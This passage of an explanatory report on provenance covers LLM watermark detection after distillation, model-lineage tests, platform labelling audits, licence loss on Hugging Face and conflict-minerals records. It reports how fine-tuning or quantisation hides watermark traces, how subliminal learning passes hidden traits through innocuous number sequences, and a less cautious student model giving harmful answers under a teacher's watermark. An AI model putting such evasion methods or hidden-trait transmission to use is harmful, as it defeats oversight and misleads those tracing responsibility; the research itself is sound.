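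A student that learns its teacher's watermark can also damage the teacher's reputation. Gu and colleagues trained a less cautious model on watermarked answers from a Llama 2 chat model that refused every harmful request in their test. The student gave harmful answers to 71% of the requests, and those answers had a median p-value of 0.002 in the watermark test, so someone who relied on the watermark might blame the wrong company. Gu and colleagues conclude that a watermark should show only that text came from a language model, not which one. The EU's minimum mark would still be accurate here because the student is also an AI system, but a mark that named the provider would be false.

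### Compression, further training and merging

Developers often change a model after distillation. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so the model can run on cheaper hardware, and pruning removes some weights. Chang and colleagues applied such changes to student models whose watermark depended on three preceding tokens. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, so a detection rate of 1% is no better than chance.

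| Change after distillation | API only | Weights and original training text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | Not in this comparison |
| 8-bit quantisation | 99% | Not in this comparison |
| Pruning of 10% of weights | 94% | Not in this comparison |
| 4-bit quantisation (int4) | 25% | Not in this comparison |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 93% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 4% | 100% |
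| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1% | 95% |

The 4-bit version hid the trace fairly well, but the model's score on school mathematics fell from 71% to 45%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, hardly affected the trace.

Further fine-tuning on unmarked text is the bigger problem. It made the student models better at mathematics and left almost no trace that an API test could detect. A test of the weights still found the trace, but it used the developer's own training text, which an outside investigator would rarely have.

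The 2024 experiment covered an intermediate case, in which the tester had the weights but not the training text. The student had trained on a mixture with 10% marked text. A second fine-tuning on human-written text raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence, so access to the weights seems to matter more than access to the data once a model has had further training.

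None of these watermark experiments measures the effect of merging, in which a developer combines the weights of two or more models. Averaging a radioactive model with an unmarked one would presumably dilute the trace, but estimating by how much would require a test.

### Tests of descent without a watermark

An investigator can also look for similarities that nobody planted in the models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) starts from the observation that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a fine-tuned model tends to answer more like its parent than like unrelated models.

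The test sends the same short, random prompts to every model and compares the first token of each answer. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue the same way. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which they give the same first token. The tester then compares the suspect model's similarity to its supposed parent with its similarity to unrelated control models.

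Suppose that, over 3,000 prompts, the suspect agrees with the supposed parent 60% of the time and with the closest control model 50% of the time. The z-score for the difference is about 7.8, so the test classifies the suspect as descended from the supposed parent. If agreement with the supposed parent were 52%, the z-score would be about 1.5 and the p-value 0.06, just above the 0.05 threshold. The suspect must agree significantly more often with the supposed parent than with any control model, after a correction for the number of comparisons.

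Nikolić and colleagues used over 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters each. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the test's positive results were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the fine-tuned models (its recall). With more prompts, the test found more true descendants but also flagged more models that were similar for other reasons, such as overlapping training data.

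The choice of controls had a large effect on accuracy. In the more varied of their two collections, with only four randomly chosen control models, fewer than 10% of the positive results were correct. A specialised coding model will seem closely related to another coding model if all the controls are general chatbots. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the developer isn't trying to defeat the test, so their figures are probably too optimistic for a dispute in which the developer has something to hide.

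The evidence can be much stronger if the weights are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines whether two models began training from separate random weights, and one version of its test gives exact p-values. Another version can identify individual parts of one model that were reused in another. For example, it identified the parts of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to initialise the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

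Under this narrow definition of "independent", the second developer's model is independent of the chatbot if it starts from its own random weights, even if it is trained only on the chatbot's answers. A weight comparison can reveal unacknowledged fine-tuning, but the chatbot's provider needs a radioactivity test to detect training on the chatbot's answers.

### More than one generation of fine-tuning

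Similarity between two models doesn't show which came first. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) try to infer this order as well, for whole families of models.

Fine-tuning a model on a set of summaries makes it assign a higher probability to those summaries, and its descendants inherit part of the increase. If model A shows the increase only for summaries, and model B shows it for both summaries and translations, B is more likely to be A's child than A's parent. Ogawa and colleagues' main method calculates such differences for every pair of models and finds the family tree that best fits them.

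The experiment used 25 purpose-built trees of models, most with two generations of fine-tuning and some with three. Given the exact training examples, the method identified the correct parent for 74% of the models. With similar examples that the models hadn't trained on, it was right for 56%. Guessing would have been right for about 17% of the models in most of the trees.

The test recognised an ancestor model's training task in 22 of 24 cases when it used the exact training examples, but in only 11 of 24, about chance, when it used similar ones. Even with similar examples, the trace of each model's own latest training was still fairly clear. An outsider who doesn't have the data may therefore learn what a model was last trained on but not where it came from before that.

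Even these results depend on favourable conditions. The investigator must have every model in the family, know which training tasks are possible, and receive the probabilities behind each answer, not just the text. Ogawa and colleagues also leave out merged models, which have several parents and so don't fit into a tree. When they compared the weights directly, they recovered every parent–child link in every tree, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

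### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can influence a student model without supplying any text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scores the student's answers, and the student learns from the scores. The scores alone left a detectable mark on the form of the student's answers and its way of solving problems. The mark was still detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more. A dataset of scores contains no text for a provider to watermark or a data firm to check.

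Subliminal learning raises a similar difficulty for training data that people can read. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", that contained no reference to cats. A student fine-tuned only on such sequences sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too, both when asked for its favourite animal and in other answers, such as "Purrfect!"

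Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open-weight Qwen model. Other researchers later found it in a small Gemma model. The effect seems to occur mainly when teacher and student share a base model. If so, a developer who trained a different base model on the same numbers would face less risk.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the risk depends on the training method as well as the data. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper concentrates on open-weight models, and the explanation is harder to check for the models in which the effect was most reliable.

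In these experiments, inspecting the data would not have revealed the teacher model's unusual trait. A data firm could read every sequence, find nothing about cats and honestly certify the dataset as harmless. A watermark wouldn't help much, since it could show that a model wrote the numbers but not that the model had the trait. The second developer would need a record of which model produced the data and what instructions that model had received. The EU's training-data summary might name the teacher, but developers don't have to include the instructions under its heading for synthetic data.

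### What an investigator could prove

Suppose the first provider watermarks all of its chatbot's answers, and these make up a fifth of the second developer's fine-tuning text. The second developer publishes the weights. A third party then fine-tunes the model on unwatermarked customer conversations and sells the resulting chatbot through an API.

After one generation, the provider has a good chance of showing that the model learned from its watermarked text. It can download the weights and test them with its secret key. In the 2024 experiment, watermarking 5% of the training text was enough for detection, even without access to that text. A positive result wouldn't show that the second developer took the text directly from the provider, since the data firm might have collected answers that users had posted on public websites. It also wouldn't show that anyone had broken the provider's terms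 of use.

If the second developer kept the weights secret, the outcome would be uncertain. Chang and colleagues' API method failed when the share was 10% and worked well when it was 75%, and a share of 20% falls between the two.

After two generations, a direct test of the customer service chatbot would probably fail, because the last round of fine-tuning has hidden the trace from anyone who sees only the answers. But the investigator could work back one step at a time, using Nikolić and colleagues' test to link the chatbot to the second developer's published model, and then a radioactivity test to link that model to the first provider. If the two tests succeed 85% and 95% of the time, independently of each other, the investigator can prove the whole chain in about 81% of cases.

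This resembles the one-step rule for food and has the same weakness. If the second developer never published its model, or deleted it, no intermediate model is available to test.

The second generation could also be another distillation, in which a fourth company trains a new model on the customer service chatbot's answers. None of the experiments above covers this case. The first provider's trace would probably be very faint, since the chatbot's answers contain at most a weak copy of that provider's watermark. But EU law requires the chatbot's seller to mark those answers, so the new model might carry a detectable trace of the seller's watermark. The investigator could then trace the new model to the chatbot but not to the first provider's model.

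A law that attached consequences to "descent" would have to define it. The definition could cover only models that start from another model's weights, which is close to how the EU's rules on modified models work. The customer service chatbot would then descend from the second developer's model, but that model would not descend from the first provider's. A broader definition could include models trained on another model's outputs, and a still broader one could include models trained on another model's scores.

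If outputs count, the law also needs to set a minimum amount. People post chatbot answers across the web, so without a minimum, almost every new language model would count as a descendant of every popular chatbot. A percentage could be misleading unless the law also stated what it was a percentage of. In the 2024 experiment, 5% of the fine-tuning text was about 700,000 tokens. If the developer had first trained the model on 10 trillion tokens of other text, those 700,000 tokens would be 0.000007% of all its training text.

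The standard of proof would have to depend on how the investigator chose the suspect. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a provider that tested 10,000 unrelated models from a repository would wrongly accuse about ten developers. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ would reduce the expected number of false accusations to 0.1, but Chang and colleagues' method would need at least 99,999 decoy keys to reach it, and the teacher model would have to generate a new set of answers under each key.

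A negative result would be weak evidence of independence, because ordinary fine-tuning can hide a trace and the investigator may have asked about the wrong subject. If such tests alone determined whether one model descends from another, developers would have a reason to keep their weights secret and train a little longer. It would be safer to define descent by what the developer did, require a record of it, and use the tests to catch false records.

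## Audits of platforms and model repositories

A record of origin is useful only if companies along the pipeline keep it and read it. Journalists and researchers have tested whether they do by uploading marked AI files to social media platforms and checking what happened to the files. Others have compared the licences and parent models that developers declare on Hugging Face.

### Upload tests

Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, posted AI-generated images and videos 516 times on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and reported in October 2025 that the platforms had labelled 169 of the posts (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool.

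The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports a smaller test from the same month. Reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried content credentials and posted it to eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube warned viewers, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, where few people look.

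In March 2026, Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a file got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used for the upload and the platform.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran the main test since the EU's marking rule took effect. On 21 September, they asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic picture and video of a person walking down the street, which gave them 17 files. They posted these across four platforms from an empty account and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

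| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the tests used different tools and the second covered very few files. But Instagram's improvement is probably real. After the March audit, IPTC concluded that Instagram was checking an older metadata field and ignoring C2PA records. In September, Instagram labelled all 11 files that had a verifiable C2PA record.

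The September test also fell within the EU's grace period for systems already on the market. Repeating the test in 2027 would be a fairer measure of the law.

### Where the label gets lost

When a platform shows the picture of the flooded railway station without a label, the cause may be the generator, the upload process, the platform's software or the design of its pages.

Some generators never add a mark. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38% of them. Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable signals in 15 of their 17 files, and the other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark. That is encouraging, but ten popular tools are only part of the market.

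A company may also mark the output of one product but not another. The Washington Post noted that the version of Sora for software developers added neither content credentials nor a visible watermark. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI is adding a watermark to ChatGPT answers in the EU, while companies that use its models through the API have to opt in. A chatbot built on OpenAI's API could produce unmarked answers unless its seller changes a setting.

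Platforms also strip marks during upload. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect, which include the SynthID watermark. This matches the laboratory results, in which re-encoding destroyed attached records but hardly affected the best image watermarks.

TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the file, both in ordinary metadata and as a C2PA record. If a reader downloaded the station picture from TikTok and reposted it elsewhere, the next platform would therefore receive a new record with the file. China requires platforms to do something similar, but the EU does not.

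The most common failure in September was that a platform received a marked file but did not label it. Of the 59 uploads, 23 went unlabelled. Eighteen of those had a machine-readable signal when they arrived, and the other 5 were Luma files, which made up 7 of the 59 uploads.

IPTC's analysis of the March audit explains how this can happen. Meta AI wrote its disclosure into a standard photo metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put theirs in C2PA records. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not the photo field, so it recognised all the files from Google and OpenAI but none from Meta. Pinterest read the photo field and OpenAI's C2PA records, but it couldn't interpret the more complex version of the standard that Google used. Both platforms labelled 67% of the files, which is what an even split of files across the three companies would produce, but they needed different fixes.

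IPTC recommends that generators write the disclosure in both places. This would take little effort and would have helped with most of the mismatches IPTC found in March.

An outside auditor can't always tell whether a platform ignores a mark or reads it without displaying anything. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

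Even when a platform adds a label, viewers may not see it. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and found that only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. Viewers had to open the post's description to see the rest.

Readers who want to check a file themselves need a detector. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six and fooled all but one of those. Text detection had not improved much by 2 December, when the grace period ended. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had written a text. Signatories to the EU code have until February 2027 to solve this problem.

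### Labelling rates and preservation rates

The survival formula pⁿ should use the preservation rate, which measures what the next recipient gets, rather than the labelling rate, which covers only what viewers see on one platform.

A platform can label a synthetic video without preserving its provenance record. In the Washington Post's test, one of eight platforms disclosed that the video was synthetic, but none preserved its record. YouTube labelled Luma's video in September although the file had no machine-readable signal, probably using a detection system it had introduced in May. Conversely, a post with no label may still contain a working watermark.

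Cubing the 61% from September would therefore not predict how many pictures still have a mark after three platforms. The second platform may label far fewer files if the first strips the metadata, because it can then rely only on the watermark, but it might label more if the first is TikTok. To measure this, an auditor would have to download each post and upload it to another platform, which Rijsbosch and colleagues did not do.

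### Content already in circulation

Upload tests use files with intact marks, but people who post deceptive content may remove the marks first. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also looked for deepfakes that other people had posted. They searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and classified a random sample of the results by hand, following the European Commission's guidelines.

Of 400 posts from these searches, 43 were deepfakes, and the platforms had labelled 14 of those (33%). With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. The whole sample also included 100 posts found with words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", and its deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

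The sample probably omits the most convincing fakes, because the researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs. Five posts in which they saw no clear signs had an AI label from the platform. Some labels also did not come from machine-readable marks, since creators themselves had added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok.

Advertisers seem to disclose even less. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, describes a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. Resemble AI, which sells detection software, flagged about one file in eleven as containing AI-generated media, and only two of those files disclosed it. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and its detector surely makes mistakes. But if it wrongly flagged 1% of roughly 34,000 genuine files, about 340 of the flagged files would be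 false alarms, still leaving some 3,000 AI files with at most two disclosures. EU law requires a visible label only for deepfakes, so not all of these files would need one. Resemble AI judged that 70% of the AI media was made to look real.

*Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) reported on 7 December that Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube had not labelled well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. This does not necessarily breach the AI Act, since Article 50 doesn't require streaming services to mark other people's songs and doesn't cover recordings made before August.

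### Signed photographs on news sites

News organisations have been among the main supporters of content credentials, but few of the pictures on their websites carry them. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports an automated survey of news sites that had analysed 6,845 images by 1 July 2026 and found a C2PA record in 15 of them (0.22%).

Four of the 15 records were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker or news publisher had signed any. Thirteen records were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its picture, which typically means a delivery system re-encoded the file after signing.

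The survey can't show how many of the other 6,830 images once had a record. Some photographers may have used cameras that don't sign pictures, and some publishing systems may have stripped the records. Either way, if only 0.2% of genuine photographs have a valid camera record, the earlier calculation gives a probability of 0.501 that an image without one is AI-made. That is barely above the initial 0.5, so the missing record is practically worthless as evidence.

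### Chinese labels abroad

Rijsbosch and colleagues' test provides limited evidence of how China's labelling rules work in practice. Files from Kling, a generator made by the Chinese company Kuaishou, contained a metadata tag marked "AIGC" (AI-generated content), which appears to be the hidden label that Chinese law requires. But the four platforms labelled only one of the seven Kling uploads. They labelled three of four uploads from another generator, HappyHorse, whose files had the same kind of tag. The difference suggests that the platforms relied at least partly on something other than the tag.

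This evidence does not cover compliance on Chinese platforms, which must read the tag and add their own entry. It does show that a mark can satisfy the law in a company's home country and still go unread abroad.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Model developers have no equivalent of an upload test, but many state on Hugging Face which model they started from and which licence applies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these statements to draw family trees from 1.86 million models.

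The trees vary greatly in shape. One starts with a model from IBM's Granite series and has 146 descendants over five generations. The original model has 18 direct children, but only two of them have children of their own. An inspector who checked the original model and those two children would have checked the models from which every later generation descends.

Licences are a useful test of provenance duties because they can require developers to pass information on. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to give recipients a copy of the agreement. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links and found that they differed in 15% of cases. If this rate held independently at every step, 44% of models would still have the original licence after five generations (0.85⁵).

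When developers change a licence, however, they tend to replace a restrictive one with a permissive one, which lets people do almost anything as long as they credit the source. Models derived from Gemma that changed licence most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences without Gemma's conditions. A restrictive licence is therefore likely to disappear sooner than the average suggests. Some changes may be lawful, but Laufer and colleagues think developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement.

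Developers who join the pipeline later also have less documentation about the earlier stages. The page describing a derived model is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derived models have pages with text marked as automatically generated.

These figures cover only the parents that developers declared. A developer who conceals a model's parent doesn't appear in the trees, so the true loss of information must be greater.

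### Licences from dataset to application

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed licences over a longer route, from datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications on GitHub. The researchers searched GitHub for code that uses popular models and checked that each program called the model instead of just mentioning it in a comment. They then applied compatibility rules to each pair of licences.

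| Step | Links checked | Share with a licence conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% |

Most of the conflicts in the second row involve licences written for AI models, which often forbid certain uses and require developers to pass those terms on. Only 0.4% of applications built on models under these licences kept this type of licence.

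The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on how the rules treat these AI licences. Under the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool, which was designed for conventional software, the rate for the same step is 3.2%. An application may also lawfully have one licence for its own code and another for the model it uses. If the application only tells the user's computer to download the model, its developer may not be distributing the model. The study is therefore better evidence of missing information than of lawbreaking, since someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn what the model's licence forbids.

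Jewitt and colleagues calculate that application developers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in the second row by choosing a different licence. But if a model's training data is licensed for non-commercial use only, changing the model's licence cannot remove that restriction.

*Don't Trust the Label*, a follow-up study by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), traced 232,270 complete chains, each with one dataset, one model and one application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset, 88.8% led to a model with a definite licence, which hides the gap and suggests permissions that nobody had established.

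One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 applications use. Its page shows the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three require anything derived from them to keep the same terms, but a developer who looked only at the model's page would not know about these dataset terms.

In the chains where all three items had a licence, 37.5% lost at least one type of condition. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every licence type with stronger conditions survived less than 7% of the time. Share-alike terms, which require derived works to keep the same conditions, survived in 739 of 15,678 cases.

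The 95.1% rate for permissive licences could reflect habit rather than care, since a developer who ignored the dataset's licence and chose a permissive one by default would still count as having preserved it. As with platform labels, a correct licence at the end of the pipeline doesn't prove that anyone passed it on. The rates for stronger conditions are better evidence that developers preserve licence terms deliberately, because few developers choose those conditions by default.

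### A few datasets behind most of the gaps

The missing licences come mostly from a few popular datasets. Jewitt and colleagues ranked the unlicensed datasets by how often a model trained on them acquired a definite licence, and the top 10% accounted for 89.5% of these cases. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of training images, had no declared licence and fed into 243 models and 1,709 applications. The Pile, a text collection, fed into 2,139 applications.

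This makes popular datasets a possible choke point, a stage with so few participants that checking them covers most of the flow. Clarifying the terms of a few dozen collections could repair a large share of the chains, but it wouldn't be enough, because developers also drop clearly stated terms. For example, the Wikipedia dataset declares two kinds of licence with strong conditions, but only 86 of the 4,849 chains that start from it keep both to the end.

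The 62.3% is a share of chains, and one popular dataset can appear in thousands of them. The share of individual datasets or developers with a problem could therefore be quite different.

A declared licence can also be wrong from the start. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence although the authors and publishers had granted no such rights. Several companies trained models on it. In a lawsuit against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, so the company's liability depended on where the books had come from, regardless of any label. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

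### Hand-overs without a declared record

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and often gave the wrong one for the rest. Jewitt and colleagues cite figures showing that the problem persists on Hugging Face, where 74.7% of datasets and 65.0% of models have no recognisable licence tag.

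Information about training data is even scarcer. Only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in the site's metadata, so the 2026 study could not trace the other 93% to their data. Developers who declare their data may be more careful than the rest, which would make the true rate of loss higher than the study suggests. They may also be less careful, and Jewitt and colleagues say they can't tell whether the bias makes their estimate too low or too high.

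Auditors can find even less evidence of distillation if the developer has a reason to hide it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and of training their own models on the answers. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month. Anthropic based its accusation on account records that only it can inspect. Such records can show who collected the answers, but an investigator would need the second developer's training records or one of the statistical tests described earlier to show which model was trained on them.

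## Compliance records for minerals, food and timber

Companies that trade in minerals, food and timber have had provenance duties for much longer than AI companies. Their filings, and officials' attempts to trace products back through their records, show how such duties work in long supply chains.

### The US conflict minerals rule

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) make money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, for example by charging miners for access to the mines. In 2010, the US Congress tried to reduce this income through section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which makes manufacturers report on where these metals came from. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted the detailed rule in 2012, and companies first filed under it in 2014.

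The rule puts the duty near the end of the supply chain, unlike a first-operator rule, which puts it at the start. A listed phone maker has to find out about ore that changed hands many times after it was mined, and many of the firms in between have no legal duty to answer its questions.

*Conflict Minerals* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the rule's three steps. A company first checks whether its products need any of the four metals to function or to be made. If they do, it conducts a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry" to find out whether the metal may have come from the DRC or one of nine neighbouring countries. If it has reason to believe that the metal may have come from there and may not be scrap, it must carry out due diligence. This means investigating the source and chain of custody by a recognised method and describing its efforts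 in a separate report. The company may still use metal from a mine that a militia controls, because the rule requires only disclosure.

### What the filings say

GAO randomly sampled 100 of the 1,017 filings from 2023. An estimated 94% of companies went on to conduct due diligence. Of those, 62% could not determine whether their minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours, 33% concluded that they may have, and 5% gave no clear answer. None concluded that all their minerals came from elsewhere. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points.

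Even the 33% had only partly succeeded, since "may have come from one of ten countries" does not identify a mine. Of the companies that did due diligence, only 15% said they could tell whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of those said the minerals had not. Companies that found their minerals had financed armed groups may have preferred to answer "could not determine", which an outsider can hardly disprove.

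The figures from earlier years measure slightly different things. Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, studied the first round of filings, from more than 1,300 companies. Almost 80% admitted that they could not determine the minerals' country of origin, and only 1% could say with certainty that their products were conflict-free. Companies that operated in many countries and had large, dispersed supply chains were less likely to declare their products conflict-free. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016) found that 67% of the companies that did due diligence in 2015 were "unable to confirm the source" of their minerals, a looser wording than GAO used in later reports.

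Companies answered the same question in 2020, 2022 and 2023. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) reports that 44% could not determine an answer after due diligence in 2020, and its *Conflict Minerals* (2023) reports 53% for 2022. The share rose to 62% in 2023, but the rest of the answers suggest that tracing is not getting worse.

| | 2020 filings | 2023 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that did due diligence | 78% | 94% |
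| **Of these:** | | |
| Could not determine the origin | 44% | 62% |
| Minerals may have come from the DRC or its neighbours | 38% | 33% |
| No clear answer | 18% | 5% |

Part of the increase probably comes from companies that used to give no clear answer and now say they don't know. More companies also did due diligence, perhaps including some with harder cases. The share of all companies that reached a finding was about 30% in 2020 (0.78 × 0.38) and 31% in 2023 (0.94 × 0.33), so it barely changed despite three more years of practice.

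### Questionnaires to suppliers

A manufacturer usually starts by asking its direct suppliers, in a questionnaire, which smelters or refiners processed their metal. The suppliers ask their own suppliers, and the answers come back up the chain. In 2023, about 95% of companies used such surveys, and nearly all of those used the same template, from an industry body, the Responsible Minerals Initiative.

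A common template solves the format incompatibility that kept LinkedIn from reading Meta's labels, but it can't make suppliers reply. GAO estimates that 42% of the companies that surveyed their suppliers got less than a full response. Some distributors refused, saying they were not manufacturers. 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers.

Suppliers often answer for their whole business rather than for the product the customer bought. If a component maker buys tin from 30 smelters, it may list all 30, even if the parts it sold to a phone maker contain tin from only two. The phone maker then can't tell which smelters its tin came from. About two thirds of companies named complex supply chains or missing product-level information as a problem. Some electronic components go back and forth between two or three factories before they move on, and one company may have about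 1,000 suppliers across all tiers.

### Smelters as a choke point

One Congolese official estimated that the DRC alone has 4,000 to 5,000 mines for the four metals. Thousands of manufacturers are at the other end of the chain. Between them, nearly all the ore passes through a limited number of smelters and refiners, which GAO has called a "choke point".

The main programme for auditing these plants is the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. Independent assessors examine a smelter's management and purchasing, and the programme publishes a list of smelters that meet its standard. Manufacturers compare this list with the smelters their suppliers have named. In 2023, an estimated 79% of filing companies used data from this kind of audit programme. One company had removed every non-conforming smelter from its supply chain.

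The smelter also destroys the physical evidence of where ore came from, because it mixes ore from several sources and melts it. The auditor therefore relies largely on documents, which GAO warned in its 2016 report may be open to fraud. There are more opportunities for fraud when metal is processed in several stages at different plants.

Auditors also learn more than they pass on. Smelters regard their sources as commercially sensitive, so some programmes tell manufacturers only whether a smelter buys from high-risk or low-risk countries. Others publish one combined list of countries for all their smelters. A phone maker may therefore know that its tin came from a smelter in good standing but be unable to tell the SEC which country the ore came from, even when someone else in the chain knows.

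The law also places no direct duty on the smelters, which are the choke point. Some smelters have left the audit programmes, arguing that many of their direct customers don't have to file with the SEC. Others in the industry told GAO that manufacturers may be putting less pressure on smelters to take part. To use the choke point fully, lawmakers would have to put a duty on the smelters, many of which are in other countries.

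### From the mine to the smelter

Several schemes use tags to track ore between mine and smelter. Workers bag ore from an approved mine and attach a numbered tag, and traders and exporters record the number as the bag changes hands. The tag does not show that the ore in the bag came from the mine on the label. GAO cites a 2022 investigation in which the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had let in ore from unapproved mines, some occupied by armed groups, under the names of approved ones.

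Approvals also go out of date. A mine with the best rating needs a new inspection every year, but a Congolese official said that inspectors had visited only about two thirds of the country's small-scale mines between 2017 and 2021. Many of the mines are remote and dangerous to reach.

Gold is the hardest of the four metals to trace. It is valuable in small quantities and easy to carry and melt, and Congo's taxes and fees on legal exports are higher than those in neighbouring countries. UN investigators reported in 2019 that smugglers took most gold from small-scale Congolese mines out of the country, usually to Dubai. There it can enter the legal supply with new papers.

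### Effects on violence

Congress wanted traceability to reduce violence, so GAO also tested whether violence had fallen. It divided the eastern DRC into territories likely to be strongly affected by the law and those less likely to be. Territories in the first group had been under a Congolese government mining ban in 2010 and 2011 or had a mine on the US State Department's map of conflict areas. GAO compared violence in the two groups from 2004 to 2022, allowing for differences in mineral prices, rainfall and earlier violence.

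GAO found no evidence that violence had decreased. In the strongly affected territories with gold mines, the monthly chance of a violent event rose by 43% to 95% in the average territory, compared with before the act. GAO did not find the same spread of violence around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. Earlier studies suggest that armed groups moved from these metals to gold, which is harder to trace and goes mostly to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC rule does not cover.

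The SEC's staff raised serious objections, which GAO printed with the report. GAO had counted the effects of the "SEC rule" from July 2010, when Congress passed the act, although companies filed nothing until 2014. The act also covered all of the eastern DRC, so the comparison territories were not a true control group. Other events, such as the M23 militia's rebellion in 2012 and 2013, had hit some territories much harder than others, and the model's estimates of the law's effects could include the effects of those events.

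The staff also complained that GAO had left out an important result from a 2024 study by Baik and colleagues, which found that conflicts in the mining regions fell by about 35% relative to other regions once companies had to file. GAO replied that it had made some adjustments but that these did not materially change its findings.

The objections weaken the claim that the law spread violence more than the claim that it failed to reduce violence. But Baik and colleagues' result is also evidence against the second claim, so the law's overall effect remains in dispute. There is more agreement about gold. GAO notes that the same 2024 study found conflict became less likely in territories with a typical number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines and more likely in those with a typical number of gold mines. If armed groups did switch to gold, tracing changed their behaviour but moved part of the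 problem to the goods that were hardest to trace.

It was unreasonable to expect disclosure to end the war, because armed groups also tax households and roads, loot, and kidnap for ransom. Experts told GAO that they would not expect the rule alone to reduce violence meaningfully.

### Weak enforcement since 2017

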